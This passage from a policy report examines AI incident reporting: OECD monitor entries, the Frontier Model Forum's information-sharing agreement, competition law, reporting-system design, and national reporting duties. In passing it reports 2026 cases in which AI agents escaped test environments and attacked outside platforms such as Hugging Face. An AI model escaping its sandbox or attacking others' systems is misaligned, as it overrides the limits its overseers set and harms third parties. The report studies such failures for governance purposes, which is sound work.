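News-based collections also contain little about failures inside AI companies. MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify entries in the AI Incident Database, labels only 2% of them as happening before deployment. The 2026 agent breaches are in this group.

### Two entries from the OECD's monitor

AIM's entry on the Hugging Face breach, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*, shows the limits of a record built from news reports. Its AI-written summary says that models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic escaped controlled environments and attacked outside platforms, "notably Hugging Face". A reader could easily conclude that all three companies' models attacked Hugging Face, but only OpenAI's did. The summary is also wrong to say that Anthropic's models escaped, because their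 test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

The entry lists the affected party as "Business" and the types of harm as economic, reputational and human rights. The explanation mentions damage to property and the AI ecosystem, but gives no reason for the human rights label. The summary and labels leave out when the breach happened, which models took part, how they got out and what OpenAI changed afterwards. An engineer would have to look for these facts in the linked articles or OpenAI's report.

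The OECD's *Open-Source AI Agents Cause Security Breaches and Financial Harm in China* is vaguer. It combines data breaches, manipulated models, deepfake scams, stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts in one record and mentions agents "like OpenClaw", but doesn't identify a victim, give an amount of money or explain any of the attacks. Someone counting AIM entries would count all this as one incident. A bundled entry like this can hide a pattern that should have reached a pool's threshold, whereas duplicates make the pool reach it too early.

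Entries like these still show that a kind of failure occurs and where to start reading about it. Ezell and colleagues think such high-level records are useful for following broad trends, but not for finding causes. *The Agent Incident Registry* proposes mandatory fields for how an agent failed. It also proposes giving each record a permanent number that doesn't depend on how the incident is classified, as the CVE list does for software flaws. Regulators in two countries could then use the number to confirm that they were discussing the same case, even if they disagreed about its cause.

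Company filings fill few of the gaps. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved had told American investors. The companies had reported only 33 of them (1.7%), and for half of the incidents they never mentioned that type of risk in their filings, before or after. US securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so a company can lawfully leave out an incident that hurt other people but cost it little. The study excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because it covered only companies that file with the US securities regulator.

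### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers can also warn each other directly. The main exchange for this is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which are all American.

In March 2025 the forum announced that every member had signed a voluntary agreement to share information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

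- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways of poisoning training data
- threats, meaning attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them, with details of the attackers and their methods
- capabilities of concern, such as help with weapons, advanced hacking or autonomous action

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement has no separate category for incidents. It clearly covers a new jailbreak, and it might cover an agent that escapes from a test, as an example of autonomy. It probably doesn't cover a chatbot that worsens a user's depression, because it is limited to major risks to national security and public safety. The Forum's *Progress Update*, published about a year later, treats incident reporting as a separate route that the Forum's exchange should be able to work alongside.

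According to the update, members have shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and this has helped them make their models safer. It doesn't report how many warnings members shared or how quickly information moves, and it gives no example of a flaw that a member fixed as a result. The full agreement isn't public, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*. The Future of Life Institute, which assesses AI companies' safety practices, called the details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear". The forum has good reason not to publish working jailbreaks, but it could safely publish yearly totals and typical response times.

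Events in the summer of 2026 offer some indirect evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic are both members, yet it was OpenAI's public statement that prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. OpenAI may also have warned the other members in confidence, but if so, the warning did not lead Anthropic to stop its hacking tests before the breach became public.

### Whether Chinese developers have an equivalent

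No comparable exchange among Chinese developers appears to be public. The Future of Life Institute lists legal duties for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba to report to the government, but no sharing within the industry. Z.ai told the institute that it has a 24-hour protocol and contact points for reaching government agencies. Chinese companies may share warnings privately, or the government may pass on what it receives.

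A Chinese developer would have trouble joining the American exchange. If a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under China's 2021 rules, a company that found one in Claude could tell Anthropic about it but not the forum's other members. *Frontier Model Forum*, a business blog post that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also began using the forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. This would make membership awkward for a Chinese developer, which would be exchanging safety warnings with companies that were using the same channel to guard against it.

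The forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, but hasn't said whether these include Chinese ones. xAI, an American company outside the forum, might be an easier first partner than a Chinese company. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares information about incidents or model failures with others in the industry.

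### Competition law

Competition law makes companies cautious about such exchanges. In the United States and the EU, rivals may not use an information exchange to coordinate prices, output or plans for new products. A warning about a dangerous capability could reveal what a competitor's unreleased model can do and roughly when it will go on sale. If all six members agreed to delay releasing their models until they had fixed a shared flaw, a customer or a smaller rival might argue that they had illegally restricted supply.

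The usual reply to antitrust concerns is that sharing technical warnings doesn't help companies fix prices. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns, and Congress added a temporary exemption for such information in 2015. The same reasoning applies well to jailbreaks and stolen credentials, but it is less convincing for capabilities of concern, where the safety warning may itself be a commercial secret. The forum says that its arrangements ensure compliance with competition law, but it still called for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing in a May issue brief (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

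Companies can reduce the legal risk by sending warnings through a neutral organisation that removes launch dates and other commercial details, and by deciding separately how to respond to the warnings. Each company could then delay its own model without promising the others that it would. This process would be slower when several companies had to act together, and in that case a government could order or expressly authorise the delay.

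A members-only exchange can also put outsiders at a disadvantage. If six large companies learn of a jailbreak and fix it, a start-up whose model has the same weakness may hear of it only after an attack. Its customers would be less safe, and it would lose business to the members for a reason unrelated to the quality of its work. Warning non-members once they can receive the information securely would address the competition complaint and protect more users, although each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

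## Choosing a design for shared AI incident reporting

The Frontier Model Forum's exchange serves six American companies, so a government that wants to learn from failures abroad has to build or join another system. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries (nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare) and describe the design of any reporting system as a set of seven decisions.

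### Seven decisions

| Decision | Options | What older industries do |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning, or accountability for harm | Few systems manage both |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims or the public; a regulator or a neutral body | For pesticides, farm workers, doctors, poison centres and laboratories all contribute |
| Type of event | Safety, rights or security | Most systems don't take both safety and rights reports |
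| How far the danger went | A flaw, exposure of the flaw, a near miss or actual harm | Nuclear power and aviation take reports of flaws as well as incidents |
| Compulsion | Voluntary, or required by law | Device makers' compulsory reports make up about 90% of the FDA's central database |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Compulsory company reports are mostly open or confidential |
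| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or enforcement | Pesticide reports move up from local to state to national bodies |

These decisions depend on each other. If the purpose is learning, a neutral receiver usually works better than a regulator, as it has in aviation, where NASA receives the reports. Regulators may even have a reason to discourage reports, since a long list of failures in their industry reflects badly on them.

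A reporting system that works in one industry may attract few participants in another. The US railway regulator modelled a confidential system on aviation's and, as in aviation, asked NASA to run it. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model suits AI any better. AI developers compete intensely and share little about their models. Unions help to run some of aviation's voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost none.

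Evidence from cybersecurity suggests that mandatory reporting works, but that companies will exploit gaps in the wording of the rules. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari on American states that made companies report data breaches to the state attorney general. Consumer complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because the duty to report deterred careless practices. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

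Whether an incident involves safety or security matters most when a report crosses a border, because officials may have to withhold details of a security flaw. One national form can cover both types, as long as officials separate them before sending anything abroad.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining three reporting routes in one system. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, other people and groups could report voluntarily under clear guidelines, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have a separate, easy way to report. All three routes would use the same classification, and an independent agency would investigate the most significant cases.

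The public route would probably miss many incidents without help from companies. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. An AI service provider may be a small business that built its product on another company's model. Its customers' complaints will help other users of the model only if the business passes them on.

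Wei and Heim studied only American systems and did not weigh the benefits of reporting against its costs. The seven design decisions they identify are a good checklist, but they don't prove that any particular design would work for AI.

### How many regimes an exchange would have to connect

Differences in reporting rules extend beyond the United States, the European Union and China. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty middle-power jurisdictions and divided a reporting duty into four parts: a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Ten of the twenty have no reporting duty of their own. EU law covers two of these, France and Germany, but the other eight (Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates) have no reporting duty at all.

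Only six of the survey's 27 reporting provisions state a deadline in hours or days, and all six come from the EU, India or Brazil. Three provisions have both a deadline and a consequence: two in EU law and one that applies only to Brazil's courts.

| Jurisdiction | What triggers a report | Deadline | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, partly under the voluntary Code | Fines |
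| Brazil, courts only | Adverse events involving generative AI | 72 hours | Corrective order |
| India, cybersecurity guidelines | Cyber incidents, including attacks that use AI | 6 hours | None |
| South Korea, voluntary guidelines for financial firms | An AI incident that threatens the financial system, or signs that one may happen | Immediately | None |
| Israel, guidance on money laundering | Suspicions that arise from generative AI or deepfakes | No fixed number of hours or days | None |
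| Singapore, recommendation | Incidents above a threshold that nobody has set | No fixed number of hours or days | None |
| Kenya, national strategy | Nothing yet; the government has promised a reporting channel | None | None |

These deadlines can't be compared directly. India's six-hour deadline and Brazil's 72-hour deadline apply to different events and organisations, so Indian authorities would not necessarily hear about a given AI failure before Brazilian authorities. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions currently has a binding requirement for developers or other providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

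Several countries use reporting channels for AI incidents that they built for cyberattacks, financial crime or data protection. These channels already have staff and a known recipient, but the events that must be reported haven't changed. A model could fail badly without causing a data breach, an outage or a suspicious payment, and nobody would have to report it. Israel has partly solved this by telling financial bodies to file a report when their suspicion arises from generative AI or a deepfake. This also lets officials find the AI cases later.

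Jurisdictions also differ on which models need special rules. South Korea sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's, and adds two other conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would meet the EU's threshold but not South Korea's.

Counting France and Germany as part of the EU, and adding the United States and China, gives 20 parties. If each wanted to exchange reports with every other, separate agreements between pairs would require 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 negotiations, while a common agreement would need each party to join once. This is the strongest practical argument for a shared design, though many of those pairs would currently have few reports to exchange.

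Schwab and colleagues read laws and policies as they stood on 30 July 2026, before Australia accepted its review's recommendations on reporting. They did not test whether reports arrive or what officials do with them. Officials could still hear about incidents informally where there is no written duty to report, and might receive no reports even under a detailed rule.

### India's plan to separate reporting from penalties

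India's 2025 AI governance guidelines propose a national incident database that companies could report to without the threat of a penalty. A committee of India's central bank also wants financial regulators to take a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to reports. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that had deliberately left out penalties.

"No penalty" could mean that a company isn't fined for staying silent or isn't fined for what its report reveals. A government can offer either protection without the other, for example by fining companies that hide an incident while promising not to use a prompt and honest report against the company that files it.

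Some evidence supports that combination. American data breach laws suggest that a duty to report changes what companies do. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. However, the survey measured intentions, and companies with lawyers may respond differently from doctors.

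Experts reached a similar view in a closed session at the Athens Roundtable, an AI policy conference held in London in December 2025. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises the session. They thought that punishment discourages disclosure, that purely voluntary systems miss serious harms, and that purely compulsory ones produce poor reports written only to comply.

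India also uses penalties elsewhere. Its 2026 rules require online intermediaries, such as social media platforms, to report certain offences, and those that fail to act can lose their legal protection. The database would therefore support learning while other systems enforce the law, much as Wei and Heim recommend. Its weakness is that companies may not use it, as happened with the American railways.

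### Four designs for sharing between countries

**National systems with a common format.** Each country would run its own system but record the same basic facts. Dixon and Frase propose a similar "federated" system within the United States, in which one authority sets minimum requirements and other bodies adapt them. Governments could agree on such requirements among themselves, perhaps starting from the OECD's common fields.

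Britain's proposed Manchester Compact seems closest to this design. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that nations must urgently unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The compact would call for incident reporting, human intervention and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes (*UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Britain will pursue it through its 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States, China and the EU. It is not yet clear whether countries would promise to share reports or only to collect them.

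In **an exchange between regulators**, each authority would keep its own reports and send selected ones to the others on agreed conditions. Most of the 36 experts at the Athens session wanted common practices across borders, because companies can otherwise exploit weak rules and some incidents will fall between jurisdictions. Others replied that countries differ in how much risk they accept, what their institutions can do and whom they trust. The Future Society recommends "interoperability rather than uniformity", so that national systems can connect without being identical. Its recommendations had notable support in the session but did not reach consensus.

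The World Internet Conference's 2026 report similarly recommends common reporting fields, near-miss sharing, specialist contact points in each country, agreed deadlines and joint exercises, while letting different systems coexist. China's internet regulator organises the conference, so the report's agreement with a roundtable held in London suggests that this design could appeal to both sides. But experts wrote both documents, and neither binds any government.

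**A central international body.** In November 2025 the same World Internet Conference committee proposed a framework centred on the United Nations. It included plans for cross-border early warnings, shared testing tools and emergency protocols that could suspend risky experiments or halt the use of a model, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research and advisory organisation Concordia AI. The newsletter also notes that official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, which suggests limited political support. The committee's 2026 report gives the United Nations a smaller role, mainly in dialogue and in helping countries build capacity.

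A central body could combine reports from countries that don't deal with each other directly. None of the rules that Schwab and colleagues mapped makes anyone responsible for spotting failures that appear across several models or countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs a central system for nuclear incidents, but generally requires countries to set up a national system before they join. If a central body for AI incidents had the same requirement, the eight jurisdictions with no reporting duty would have to set up national systems before joining.

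**An exchange among technical institutes or companies.** The Future Society wants the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government AI institutes, to help develop reporting standards and protocols for sharing information. The institutes' staff can understand a technical report, and developers may speak openly to bodies that can't fine them. But most of the institutes also lack the power to demand a report. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions in the survey have an evaluation body, and only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. China was not among the network's founding members.

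The Future Society proposes that trusted intermediaries, like those in cybersecurity, collect sensitive reports from companies and governments and pass on anonymised versions. It also wants companies that share safety information to be protected from competition law. This would open the kind of sharing done through the Frontier Model Forum to more companies and to governments.

| | Common format | Exchange between regulators | Central body | Institutes or companies |
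|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Any country that adopts the format | Authorities that may legally share | Potentially most countries | Bodies with technical staff, or firms that accept the rules |
| What they share | Comparable summaries | Selected reports, some confidential | Incidents above an agreed threshold | Flaws, test results and fixes |
| Who can see it | Anyone, once a country publishes | The authorities that receive it | Members, with public summaries if they agree | Members |
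| Main costs | New forms and translation | Negotiation and staff for each link | Permanent staff, secure systems and years of diplomacy | A secure channel and legal advice |
| How it could fail | Countries fill in the same form differently, or publish nothing | One side stops sending, and outsiders hear nothing | Members hold back serious cases | Nobody can compel a report |

None of the four designs would have guaranteed Australia an earlier warning about the Medicare breach. A common format would have made OpenAI's account easier to compare with others once it arrived. Regulators or a central body could have passed on a warning only if some authority already knew about the breach, and no authority is known to have been told in August. OpenAI might have confided in a technical institute sooner, but it would not have been required to.

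A common format and an exchange between regulators look like the best place to start, because both are useful even if only two countries take part. A central body becomes worthwhile once many countries have reports to send. Technical institutes could help at any stage by explaining reports that regulators lack the expertise to assess.

### Objections to sharing and common standards

Rival governments could hide their own failures and exploit the ones they hear about. Incident reports can't prove that a country has disclosed everything, and this problem is most severe for the proposed US–China channel. Still, each report is useful even if many others are withheld, as long as nobody treats the number of reports as the number of failures. Leaving attack methods out of reports would limit misuse.

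Companies may be harder to deal with than governments. Wei and Heim warn that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect to be sued over their reports. Sending reports to more countries could make firms more afraid of lawsuits, so an agreement should restrict what recipients may do with the reports. Aviation's no-blame rules offer some ideas, but a promise from one government doesn't bind a court in another country.

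A common standard might also preserve a bad definition for years. Schwab and colleagues note that much of the law they studied dates from 2023 to 2026, when models were considerably less capable than today's. If countries had agreed on a reporting trigger in 2023, it might well have left out agents that break into other organisations' systems.

Countries can avoid most of this problem by standardising the facts in a report and leaving each government to decide which events are reportable. The model, the version, the dates and the remedy will still matter after opinions change about what counts as "serious" harm. The standard also needs regular scheduled revisions, as the medical device codes have.

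Loose wording is also risky. When the US vehicle safety regulator was unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, the carmakers denied that defects existed and gave confusing answers. One later recalled its vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified.

A better argument against uniform rules is that different rules let countries find out what works. Kesari could measure the effect of compulsory breach reporting only because American states had different laws. But such a comparison also depends on counting complaints the same way everywhere. Countries could likewise try different deadlines and penalties, but they would need to record incidents in the same form to know which policy had worked.

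Reporting is a real burden on small firms, but sharing between governments causes little of it. Most of the burden comes from working out which events are reportable and then telling several authorities. In American cybersecurity, for example, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. Unlike a company with a thousand employees, one with ten probably can't hire someone to follow them all.

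Small AI firms would have less work if they could report an incident on one form to one recipient. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already does this for emergencies such as pollution and railway accidents, taking a single report and passing it to the right agencies. Exempting small firms altogether would save them more effort, but many of their customers' complaints would then go unreported. A reasonable compromise is to ask a small firm for a few facts, such as the product, the date and what happened, and to require the model's developer to supply the technical details.

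### Steps one country could take alone

Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close gaps in their own laws before they reach any international agreement. Britain instead plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The nuclear system suggests setting up domestic reporting first, because a country with no reports has nothing to exchange. Britain could still do both at once, since the first three steps below don't need any other government's consent.

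1. **Publish anonymised summaries.** A country without an AI reporting duty can begin with incidents that its cyber, financial and health authorities already hear about. The Future Society recommends adding standard AI codes to existing forms, which would let officials find these cases. Each summary should include the cause and the remedy, where known. The country has completed this step when anyone can download the summaries and see how many reports the authorities received in the same period, even if the number is zero. Readers can then tell how much the government has left out.

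2. **Adopt a common identifier for models.** The number should change whenever a model's behaviour changes significantly, as it does for medical software in the EU. A country with no frontier developer can't make foreign companies number their models everywhere, but it can require a number from anyone selling AI to its public bodies. Japan already sets testing requirements for generative AI through government purchasing. To test the register, an outsider could pick any model that the government uses and look up its developer, version and release date. The identifier would reveal the developer, so officials may need to leave it out of a public summary until a flaw is fixed, while keeping it in the confidential report.

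3. **Allow transfer by law.** The law should say which kinds of foreign authority may receive a report, what they may use it for and who decides. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act, which allows exchanges under confidentiality arrangements, is a possible model. The law should also protect officials who follow the procedure and give them a deadline, or reports could wait for months on someone's desk. A lawyer should be able to point to the provision that permits a transfer and name the office that approves it.

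4. **Agree an exchange with one partner.** The EU's AI Office would be a useful partner because it can demand information from developers, test their models and restrict or withdraw them. Schwab and colleagues describe how a country could organise its own database by the EU Code's categories of harm and share it with the Office, so that a report might have consequences that its own law can't impose. They warn that the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda. A neighbour of similar size would be a more equal partner but would have less influence over developers. Either way, the two sides should test the channel before they need it, as the World Health Organization did for disease outbreaks in a multinational exercise in April 2026. Each government should then publish how many reports it sent and received every year. If one says it sent twelve and the other says it received nine, the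 channel isn't working properly.

5. **Widen the exchange.** New members should be able to join by accepting the existing text. Six members would already have 15 separate links between them, and at around that size a small shared office might cost less than maintaining each link. It could also remove duplicates and look for patterns across countries. An outsider can see that the exchange has widened when a third country joins on the same terms. A more convincing sign would be a hospital, developer or regulator in one country naming a change that it made because of a report from another.
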